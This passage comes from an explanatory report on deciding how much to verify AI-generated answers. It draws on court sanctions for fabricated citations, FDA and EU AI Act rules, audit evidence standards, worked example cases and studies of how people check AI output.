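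The current international rules for clinical trials, set out in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), let monitors check a sample of the reported data against source records. Monitors must still verify the data that the trial's monitoring plan marks as more critical, and the sample may have to change if earlier checks reveal problems. These provisions took effect in the European Union in July 2025. The American regulator published its final version that September, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026).

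In practice, this can look much like the hospital's plan for its 10,000 entries. *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, the protocol of a low-risk trial, calls for monitors to verify all data on consent, eligibility, random assignment, the main outcomes and side effects, and 20 percent of everything else.

Clinical trials are a good precedent for large sets of separate answers but a poor one for a single document. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* points out that random errors hardly bias the results of a large randomised trial. They tend to affect the treatment groups equally, and the analysis averages over many patients. An error in a single document, such as a wrong dose in one patient's instructions, is not averaged out.

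### Tired checkers and rare errors

These calculations are too optimistic if the checkers miss errors. The hospital's 300 random checks take 25 hours at five minutes each, and if one entry in 200 is wrong, the checker will come across only one or two errors in that time. Attention fades during long, monotonous work. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, as experiments on finding weapons in X-ray images of luggage have repeatedly shown. It is less clear how strong this effect is when people compare AI answers with sources, but there is no obvious reason it would disappear.

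The study by Brosteanu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much professionals miss. Monitors and auditors both examined the consent process in 1,402 cases. The monitors reported problems in 432 cases, and the auditors found problems in another 76. If all of these problems were real and already existed when the monitors looked, the monitors missed about 15 percent of the cases with problems. The study didn't measure fatigue, and consent problems were common, so a tired person looking for rare errors may well do worse.

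If the hospital's checkers also miss 15 percent of errors, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2 percent, rather than 1 percent. The 9,800 entries could then contain about 115 errors instead of 98.

A team can measure how often its checker misses errors by planting some, as Huang and colleagues did. It might secretly change 20 entries, mix them in with the 300, and count how many the checker catches. If the checker caught 17, the miss rate would be about 15 percent. The planted errors also give the checker something to find about once every 16 entries, which may help them stay alert. Someone has to keep a list of the changes and reverse them afterwards, or the planted errors will stay in the data.

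Abbasi and colleagues warn that verifying unimportant data can draw attention away from critical data, so the hospital's checkers should do the 200 decisive entries, in short sessions, before they start on the 300. For each entry, they should copy the relevant words from the record instead of ticking a box, which a tired person can do without opening the record. A second person can then recheck a few of the passed entries without knowing what the first person decided.

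## Checks that professions and regulators require

A hospital can decide for itself to check 300 of its 10,000 entries, but someone who files a brief in court, sells software to doctors or signs an audit report must follow rules set by a court, regulator or professional body on how much checking is enough. Some of these rules require the same check every time, while others require more as the possible harm grows.

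### What courts require of lawyers

In American federal courts, a lawyer who files a document certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. That minimum doesn't depend on how much money is at stake or how good the lawyer's software is. Beyond it, the rule requires "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which seems to allow less checking in a small case.

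In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of several companies Flycatcher Toys sued in a trademark case, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. By his own account, he found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but never checked the citations himself. In her February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla doubted much of this account. She held that he would have broken Rule 11 even if all of it were true, because he had cited cases he had not read.

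The lawyer suspected that one of the AI reviews had introduced the false citations, which would mean the reviews made the brief worse. Otherwise, if the reviews took place as he described, they failed to catch 14 invented cases.

He also relied on accounts of cases instead of reading the cases. When he couldn't open a decision, he looked for others that cited it, which, as Failla pointed out, shows only what another court thought the case said. After she demanded an explanation for the brief, he replied with a quotation he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case about the same problem, but the words came from an online article about *Mata*. He then submitted another brief citing a nonexistent case, whose two reference numbers belong to a criminal appeal and a dispute over pet shops.

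Failla struck out his client's motion and entered default judgment, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. She did so mainly because he kept filing false citations after repeated warnings, so the first 14 alone might not have led to default judgment. In October 2026 she also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

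In an Illinois case, several people handled a draft and each left it to someone else to check the cited cases. A jury had awarded $24 million over two children's brain damage from lead paint in public housing. The housing authority's law firm asked the judge to overturn the verdict, citing a decision called *Mack v. Anderson* on the trial's central dispute about evidence. The decision did not exist. A partner had taken it from ChatGPT, and she knew that other partners would review her work, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025). The lead lawyer, whose signature was on the motion, had read it for typing errors and for facts from the trial. He told the judge that neither he nor anyone else expected him to check over 58 cases.

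Three other lawyers at the firm, including the lead lawyer, reviewed the draft, and so did the authority's in-house counsel, according to a Chicago Tribune report that Above the Law quotes. Apparently none of the five people who worked on it looked up the case.

The judge, Thomas Cushing, held that a reasonable inquiry before filing had to include reading at least the newly discovered, favourable case on the trial's central dispute, though he did not insist that the lead lawyer should have read every case. Once that case turned out to be invented, the lead lawyer should have read the rest. Instead, he told the court three times that only one citation was false. The opposing lawyer found 14 places where the motion misrepresented what cases had decided, and the firm did not blame most of its errors on AI. Reading the cases would have caught the lawyers' own mistakes too.

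Courts apply the same minimum to much smaller disputes. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with appeals that began with an incident at a city fireworks show. The court counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, though even one fake case can justify a penalty. Bush adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or anywhere else, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

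Each of the two lawyers had to pay $15,000, plus a share of the other side's legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that they had used AI. It didn't need to, because a lawyer who cites a case without reading it breaks the rule regardless of what produced the citation.

Three weeks later the Sixth Circuit returned to the subject in *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted he had not adequately checked a brief drafted by AI. He had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that at least one state has changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are accurately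 cited.

The duty to read is the same in every case, but the penalty varies. In October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but imposed no penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that penalties under the rule are discretionary and must go no further than deterrence requires. The following month, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over one brief, but fined only two of them. According to Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026), the third was local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

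### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database made up mostly of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

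Many of the 2,184 entries involve people representing themselves. When Vaquill counted the American entries, 885 were of this kind and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

A running total can only grow, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting better. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research that found fewer cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Canada's count is still rising, with 146 decisions from January to late September compared with 104 in all of 2025, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Neither trend is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

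### Where lawyers may check less

Outside court, American lawyers have more discretion. The American Bar Association, the country's main voluntary body for lawyers, published its advice on generative AI (GAI) in July 2024 as Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, as quoted by Vaquill, how much a lawyer must verify "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts often follow the association's reading of the ethics rules.

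One of its examples is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read every contract after checking the tool's summaries against a smaller set and finding them accurate. This check is similar to the hospital's random sample and has the same limits, especially for unusual contracts.

The opinion also allows less verification when a tool is made for legal work and the lawyer has good experience with it. The *Farris* brief is a warning against relying much on a tool being made for legal work. That label doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, which a lawyer can learn by testing it on their own documents.

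The opinion allows no such discretion for court filings. In a passage that the Circuit Court of Cook County cites, it requires lawyers to review AI output, including the analysis and citations, before submitting it. They must correct false statements, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. Finding omitted authority requires looking beyond the sources the AI cited.

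### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has rules on software for clinicians. These rules concern whether a doctor could check the software's recommendation, but they don't cover whether the doctor actually checks it.

Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device and so is exempt from the FDA's device requirements. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, and it must support their decisions rather than replace them. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

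*Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the FDA issued in January 2026 to replace a September 2022 version, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The conditions are legally binding, but the guidance is not. To meet the condition on independent review, the maker should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unusual data.

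Suppose a program recommends a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys. If it displays only "reduce dose", the doctor can judge whether that sounds right, which is an expert-agreement check. If it also displays the kidney test, its date and the relevant guideline passage, the doctor can open the patient's record and the guideline to check whether they support the dose. If the test is eight months old, the doctor has good reason to order a new one before changing the dose.

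A doctor treating a cardiac arrest has no time to read about an algorithm, so the FDA doesn't regard software for time-critical decisions as open to independent review in practice. Apart from urgency, the condition that software be open to such review is much the same for a mild rash as for cancer. The stakes matter mainly when software doesn't meet that condition, because it is then usually a medical device, and the FDA's requirements for devices increase with risk.

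The 2026 version is more permissive in one respect. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 version, makers generally had to offer the clinician a list of options. A list encourages doctors to compare options, so it is more important that they check the basis for a recommendation when the software gives only one.

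The weakness of this approach is that people don't always use the evidence available to them, as the Pakistani trial of physicians trained to use AI suggests. Whether doctors open it is left to their own habits and their hospital.

### How the FDA grades AI evidence about drugs

The FDA proposes to match the amount of checking to the risk when a drug company uses AI to produce evidence for the agency. The proposal is in a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The draft is not binding and may change, so a company should look for a final version before relying on the details.

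The company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly what the AI model will contribute. It then assesses the model's risk, which combines two things:

- *Model influence* is how much weight the model's output has compared with the other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong.

The company next plans how to show that the model is reliable enough for this use. It then carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can gather more evidence about the model, narrow its use or reduce its influence by adding other evidence.

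The draft gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company uses an AI model to identify which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose, while the others stay in hospital for monitoring. The decision depends only on the model, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction with no treatment nearby, so the consequence of an error is also high. The company would therefore need strong evidence that the model works.

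Now suppose a doctor also assesses every participant without seeing the model's answer, and anyone found at risk by either assessment stays in hospital. The reaction is just as dangerous, but the model has less influence because its answer alone can no longer send anyone home. Outside drug regulation, too, someone who can't make an error less harmful can often still prevent one AI answer from deciding the outcome, but this helps only if the other evidence is independent.

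### Two people for each identification

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that specify how many people must check an AI answer. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system works out who someone is by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

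The provision doesn't apply yet. The Act's main requirements were due to apply to high-risk systems of this type from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can do some of the most damage, because it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. If a country used the exception widely, the rule would apply mostly to private operators and other public bodies.

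How much the second person adds depends on how separate the two reviews are in practice. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. Both will confirm one false match in 25 if their mistakes are independent, but one in five if the second reviewer always follows the first. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because the system picks the most similar face from a large database and the same resemblance may fool two careful people.

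The Act's introductory text suggests that it may be enough for the system's log to record the two verifications automatically. Such a log would prove that two people recorded a verification, but not that the second worked without seeing the first one's verdict. An operator that wants the full benefit should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer and have both reviewers look for differences as well as similarities. It could also use other evidence, such as a ticket showing that the person was in another city.

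The rest of Article 14 requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The people in charge must also be aware of automation bias. Lawmakers set a fixed number for only one use, apparently because they did not want to leave the level of checking there to the operator.

### What auditors count as good evidence

Financial auditors have long had rules on which sources to believe. The American standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, ranks them by how the auditor obtained them, other things being equal:

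| More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company | The company's own sources alone |
| Company information produced under effective controls | Company information produced under weak controls |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly |
| An original document | A copy or a scan, unless good controls protect the conversion |

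Suppose an AI system reports that a company has $2 million in the bank. The finance director's agreement is weak evidence, since asking staff is not sufficient on its own under the standard. A scanned statement from the company is better if the auditor has reason to trust the scan. A confirmation that the bank sends straight to the auditor is better still. Under international standards, believing that managers are honest doesn't justify accepting less than persuasive evidence. A team could apply the same rule to an expert it likes and respects.

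Auditors don't check every transaction, however. They concentrate on material errors, meaning those that could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. Many auditors start with a threshold of about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which would be $500,000 for a company that earns $10 million before tax. They then plan their work around a lower figure, perhaps $375,000, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

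The percentage is only a starting point. The American securities regulator warned in 1999 that a small error may still be material, for example by turning a loss into a profit or hiding an illegal payment. If a company lost $20,000 but reports a profit of $30,000, the error is only $50,000, but investors would want to know that the company lost money.

Materiality is a graded rule, but auditors must set it by the effect on people who read the accounts, not by their own exposure. They must also record the judgement so that an inspector can question it later. These requirements reduce the temptation to count only their own losses, although auditors still estimate the risk and the company still pays them.

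### Fixed duties and graded ones

The rules differ mainly in what happens as the stakes rise:

| Rule | Required check | What raises the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| American court filings | Read every cited authority | Nothing, though a judge can vary the penalty |
| Opinion 512, outside court | Verification suited to the tool and task | A less proven tool or a more demanding task |
| FDA, software for clinicians | The clinician can review the basis | Urgency, and device rules if the software fails |
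| FDA, evidence about drugs (draft) | A plan to show that the model is reliable | The model's influence and the harm from a wrong decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people confirm each identification | Nothing, with exceptions for police and borders |
| Financial audit | Sufficient and reliable evidence | The risk and importance of an error |

A fixed duty to check applies whatever the risk seems to be, so it is most useful when the person estimating the risk would also save time by skipping the check. A lawyer who believes that AI invents one citation in 1,000 will put the chance of an invented citation in a 60-citation brief at only about 6 percent, which could easily seem acceptable on a busy day. In the *Flycatcher* brief, nearly one citation in four was invented.

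A lawyer's view of what an error would cost doesn't remove the duty to read the cited cases either. If each of 60 cases takes 15 minutes to read and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, reading them all costs $4,500. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among the American entries that involve lawyers and record a payment above one dollar, and most entries record no such payment. Under the cost rule for source checks, a lawyer who counted only the likely payment might therefore decide not to read the cases. But the opposing lawyer in Illinois spent 59.5 hours uncovering the false citations and pursuing the matter, and his clients waited longer for their money. In New York, the client lost its case.

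Other people can also rely on a fixed duty without knowing anything about the AI tool. A judge who finds a citation in a brief should be able to assume that a lawyer has read the case. If in doubt, the judge can easily test compliance. In *Whiting*, the court ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every authority they had cited, which takes little time for someone who has already read them.

Naming a responsible person makes it easier to decide whom to penalize, but it prevents errors only if that person knows beforehand what they have to read. The Illinois rule put responsibility on whoever signed, yet the lead lawyer still thought the cases were someone else's job. Under the rule, the partner who had used ChatGPT faced no penalty in that case because she hadn't signed the motion, although she had already lost her job, and another judge had fined her $10 for the same conduct in a separate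 case.

The main drawback of a fixed duty is that it takes time even where errors would do little harm. A lawyer has to read a case cited for an undisputed rule as well as the one that may decide the outcome. In a $5,000 dispute, spending $4,500 on reading cases would make the brief pointless, so the lawyer should cite fewer. This often improves the brief, but it may also leave out a useful authority.

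The burden also falls more heavily on people with less money. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* complained that he couldn't afford the main legal databases. Failla was unimpressed because the lawyer knew he could use them at a bar association library. People without a lawyer may not have that option, and they account for about 59 percent of the American entries in Charlotin's database and, according to Droit-inc, 83 percent of the Canadian decisions in one review. Telling them to read every case will help only if they can find the cases. Free public access to court decisions would probably prevent more of their errors than larger fines would.

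A fixed duty can also be too weak when the stakes are high. Reading each cited case once is the minimum for both a $5,000 dispute and a $24 million verdict, but in the larger case it would be sensible to have a second lawyer search independently for missing authorities. People tend to treat a legal minimum as the whole job, especially when a form has a box for it. A firm can avoid this by keeping the fixed duty for everything it files and adding checks as the stakes rise. Before drafting starts, it should write down who will read the cases, because otherwise each reviewer may assume that someone else has done it.

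## A checking routine worked through on three cases

A lawyer who has to read every cited case must still decide how to check the dates, sums and quotations in the same brief. Most people who act on AI answers have no fixed duty to check anything, so they can easily end up deciding how much to check while reading a confidently worded answer. It is safer to follow a routine that starts with what could go wrong.

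### The steps in order

1. Look for a fixed duty to verify. A court rule, a contract or an employer's policy may already require a particular check. Someone then has to do that check whatever the later steps suggest.
2. Name the worst plausible result of acting on a wrong answer, who would bear it, and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Mark the claims that carry the decision.
4. Ask an expert for a blind answer if agreement could settle the matter. If the loss is so large that someone has to open the source anyway, the expert's time is better spent on what the answer may have left out.
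5. Accept the answer, reject it, or go to the source.
6. Send a borderline case to a second expert, who answers without seeing the first expert's view or the AI's.
7. Record what was checked, what was not, and who decided.

Many answers need only the first three steps and a quick reading. For the others, this table gives a starting point. If the last two columns both apply, it is best to follow both.

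| Worst plausible result | A few claims | Many claims | Mixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | An expert reads the answer | An expert reads it, with a few spot checks if others will reuse it | Choose the option that does least harm if wrong |
| Costly but recoverable | A blind answer, then the source if they disagree | The source for the decisive claims, spot checks for the rest | The source, then a second expert |
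| Severe or permanent | The source for every claim | The source for every decisive claim; cut the rest or mark it unchecked | All the main sources and a second expert, with any split reported |

The user simulation in *PA-User* gives some support for checking selectively. Simulated users with a limited budget of effort verified 34.5 percent of items, while users with no limit verified 70.2 percent. The selective users still got 94 percent of the benefit in high-stakes subjects. Real people may make less sensible choices about what to verify.

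The record can be short. MIDAS gives a sample entry for a literature search in which an AI system summarised 40 papers. The entry names the tool and the task, and states that the researchers read in full the 12 papers they used and three more that they then excluded. A reader can tell from this that perhaps no one read the other 25.

The three cases below are constructed, including all their figures.

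### An engineer changes a log setting

An engineer wants a test server to write more detailed logs while she looks for a fault. An AI system tells her to change the log level from "info" to "debug" in a settings file and restart the server. She has done this on similar systems many times.

No policy covers the test server. At worst, it will fail to restart or fill its disk with log entries, and she can restore the old setting in two minutes. The answer matches what she would have typed, and reading the manual would take longer than undoing a mistake, so she accepts it.

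Making the change is also a source check, because she can see within a minute whether more detail appears in the log. She doesn't check the AI's remark that "debug" slows this server by about 5 percent, because it doesn't affect what she does. If she later wants to add that figure to the team's handbook, someone should check it first.

If the server had real customers, she would need to read the documentation and the company's privacy policy before making the change. Detailed logs can contain passwords or personal data, and once the backup system has copied them, it may be hard to delete every copy.

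The next line of the same settings file sets how long the server keeps its logs, and reducing this from 30 days to seven would delete about three weeks of records. The engineer may know this setting just as well, but restoring the old number won't bring the records back. She should copy the logs before changing the setting.

### An analyst checks a briefing with 40 claims

A city is considering replacing 20 diesel buses with electric ones for $15 million. An AI system has drafted a briefing that makes 40 claims and recommends the purchase. The council votes next week, and cancelling the contract later would be very expensive.

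The city's purchasing rules require a written quote from the manufacturer, so the analyst has to get one for the price. The worst plausible result is that the city buys buses that can't finish their routes on cold days. The analyst asks of each claim whether the recommendation would survive if it were false. Six claims carry the decision:

- the price of a bus
- its range in winter
- the length of the longest daily route
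- the size and deadline of a government grant
- the power supply at the depot
- the cost of electricity

An expert's agreement with the recommendation wouldn't be enough to justify a $15 million purchase. The analyst still asks the fleet manager for a blind answer, here a list of everything she would want to know before buying. Her list includes the cost of replacing the batteries after about eight years, which the draft omits. Checking all 40 claims against their sources would not have revealed that omission.

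The analyst now has seven points to check. He uses the manufacturer's quote, the grant's published rules, the city's route data and electricity contract, and a letter from the company that runs the power network. For the winter range, he gets records from another city that runs the same model, because the brochure gives the range in mild weather. For the batteries, he uses the manufacturer's warranty and price list. At 20 minutes each, the seven checks take two hours and 20 minutes, while checking all 40 original claims would take more than 13 hours. He then recalculates the total cost, because the total could be wrong even if every figure in it is correct.

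MIDAS suggests verifying the 20 to 30 percent of citations that anchor a literature review's argument and spot-checking the rest. For 40 claims, that would be eight to 12. The percentage is a reasonable default if nobody has marked the decisive claims, but the number of decisive claims depends on the decision, not on the length of the document.

The other 34 claims are background, such as the history of electric buses and what other cities have bought. The analyst checks five of them at random. If ten of the 34 are false, he has an 85 percent chance of finding at least one, so the spot checks are a quick way to find out whether the whole draft is bad. Five checks are too few to show that the background is free of errors. All five claims are right, so he cuts the claims nobody needs and marks any others he hasn't checked as unchecked.

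If one of the five claims had been wrong, the analyst would have had reason to check many more or to write the background again without AI. The analyst would also need to check more if the electric buses were only slightly cheaper than diesel ones, because a minor figure such as the cost of tyres could then change the recommendation. If the council were only deciding whether to borrow one electric bus for a month, the fleet manager could read the draft and the analyst could skip most of the source checks.

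### A pharmacist finds two rules for one dose

A hospital pharmacist asks an AI what dose of a blood thinner to give a 78-year-old man with weak kidneys. The AI recommends the full dose and cites the hospital's guideline, which is to halve the dose when kidney function falls below 30 millilitres per minute. The man's last result was 42. The pharmacist follows the link to the guideline and finds that the AI reported it correctly.

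She also searches independently and opens the manufacturer's official label, which says to halve the dose below 50. (The drug, the guideline and the label are all invented, and these figures are no guide to a real dose.)

Hospital policy requires her to check every dose of this drug against the label and the patient's record, so she can't rely on the guideline alone. Too high a dose could cause bleeding in the brain and too low a dose could lead to a stroke, and neither can be undone. The decision depends on the rule for halving the dose, the man's current kidney function, and whether he takes any other medicine that affects the drug.

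A colleague's agreement with the AI wouldn't settle this. Most pharmacists at the hospital learned the number 30 from the same guideline, so they would probably agree for the same reason the AI gave its answer.

The pharmacist looks for the reason the two documents differ. The guideline relies on a trial that is newer than the label but included few patients over 75. She also notices that the man's blood test is three weeks old. The documents conflict only for results between 30 and 50, so a new test could make the disagreement irrelevant. Both recommend the full dose at 55 and half the dose at 27.

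The new result is 40. The pharmacist gives a kidney specialist the patient's details and both documents, but not the AI's answer or her own view. The specialist recommends half the dose and another blood test in a week, because the trial provides little evidence about patients of this age. The pharmacist had reached the same conclusion. The doctor who prescribed the drug makes the decision, and the conflict between the sources is noted in the record. If the two experts had disagreed, the doctor and the patient should have heard both views.

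The pharmacist also confirmed from the patient's record that he takes no other medicine that affects the drug. She didn't check the AI's explanation of how the drug works. She also didn't read every trial of the drug, which is a more serious gap that the record should mention. A newer label or a safety warning from the regulator would be a reason to revisit the decision.

The next dose was not due until the evening, so waiting for the test did not delay treatment. If the patient had needed a dose at once, the team would have had to decide which dose would do less harm if it were wrong for one day. For this drug that might well be the lower dose, though for an antibiotic treating a life-threatening infection it might be the higher one.

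### What people say they do

Many people say they already check selectively. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of participants said they adjust their checks to the likely consequences of an error. The share of people who say they always check depends heavily on how researchers ask.

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. In one open question, they asked whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Seventy-five percent of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, not of all 1,503 surveyed, said they check at least sometimes.

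In the same month, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) asked 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month how often they took each of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or reading the AI's sources. Warren also led the experiment that put evidence next to each claim.

| Survey | Always check | Check sometimes or selectively | Rarely or never check |
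|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues, 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Kelley and colleagues, 890 answers, United States | 13% | 62%, including people who just said "yes" | 24% |
| Warren and colleagues, 1,000 monthly users, United States | 1.4% | 94.7% | 3.9% (never) |

The surveys covered different people, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. People can easily write "I always check" in a general answer, but they find it harder to claim this when a questionnaire lists the steps. A manager will therefore learn more by asking staff which source they opened for the last AI answer they used than by asking whether they verify AI answers.

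People also give mixed reasons for checking or not checking. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9 percent said they check when the subject is important or high-stakes. Kelley and colleagues report that 11 percent of their respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, and warn that these people may skip the check when errors are hard to spot. One respondent never checked because the point of using AI was "to be quick and that's an extra step". Saving time is a sensible reason to skip the check on the engineer's log setting, but a terrible reason to skip it on the pharmacist's dose.

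People can believe in checking AI output without being good at it. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6 percent of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less improvement in judging whether it was accurate. One student counted agreement between different AI systems as a check.

### What people do when researchers watch

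In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could use any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. People were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely when the chatbot was actually wrong.

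About 41 percent of these people checked every time, close to the 38 percent in Ryser's survey who said they always verify. So self-reports don't necessarily exaggerate how much people check. They differ more from behavior on when people check. Many people say they look further when an answer seems wrong, but in this experiment people did not check more often when the answer was wrong.

The experiment can't show whether people check more when more is at stake, because a correct answer to any of the six questions earned the same £0.10. People may well check less at home than in the experiment, where they knew that the extension was recording their visits and each page had a button that opened a web search.

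Checking didn't necessarily help either. People who opened more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not clearly so when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results mislead, so this may be an unusually hard test. Opening a web page is also just the first step in checking a source, and only 1 percent of the non-AI pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

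A much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), also found that people rarely open an AI's references. The researchers asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Their satisfaction with most systems was above 4 out of 5. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who had looked things up with ChatGPT described checking the information afterwards just seven times in their written reflections. Three more reflections mentioned an intention to verify but no actual check.

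People don't always check AI advice, even when the stakes are high. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts, posted on the discussion site Reddit, by people who had used AI for their own legal problems, such as debts, divorces and evictions. Only 17.3 percent described verifying the advice independently, and more than half of those had compared several AI models. In about a fifth of the discussions, the person asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting. Most accounts mentioned neither. Some people may have checked without writing about it, so the true share who checked is probably higher.

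Stakes seem to affect how people use AI advice. In experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often, relied on it less and answered more accurately when money depended on the answer. But people with access to AI advice still said "I don't know" less often than people without it. This is a problem for anyone following a checking routine, because "unresolved" is sometimes the correct verdict.

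Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an AI answer, checking it and relying on it, and between trying to check and succeeding. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance. None compared high-stakes and low-stakes subjects in the same experiment, so we don't know how well people adjust their checking to the stakes without a routine. Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. A team that wants people to check will probably do better by marking the decisive claims than by putting a warning on every page.

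### Testing the routine with planted errors

A team can test its routine by giving reviewers drafts with known errors. Old drafts whose claims someone has already verified are best. Nobody should plant errors in documents that are in use, such as a wrong dose in a live prescription.

The errors should resemble real ones. To test AI reviewers, Lijo planted five kinds of wrong figure in short company briefs: a figure from an old period, a year-to-date figure, another company's figure, one with two digits swapped, and a ratio calculated from the wrong number. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The test did not measure how people perform, but someone who only reads such a brief would probably miss most of these errors too.

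A test of a checking routine should include some subtle errors, because a test with only blatant ones will make the routine look better than it is. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors of different severity in scientific papers, and most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant ones.

The team should also delete important facts from some drafts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. If the bus analyst's team planted only wrong figures, it would not learn whether the fleet manager's list catches a missing battery cost.

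Litvak's result also suggests comparing which errors two reviewers miss. If both miss the same planted errors, the second review adds little, even if both are careful.

Litvak did not count false alarms, but a team should. A reviewer who questions every sentence will catch nearly all the planted errors but waste everyone's time. Some test drafts should therefore contain no planted errors.

### Auditing accepted answers and logging disagreements

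Planted errors show what reviewers can catch, but a team also needs to know which errors get through in normal work. It should regularly check a random sample of accepted answers against their sources, and the sample should be large enough to support the error rate the team wants to claim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which 1.47 percent of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented information. At that rate, a set of 50 summaries has nearly an even chance of containing no invented information, so a team could easily mistake a run of good summaries for proof that the tool is safe.

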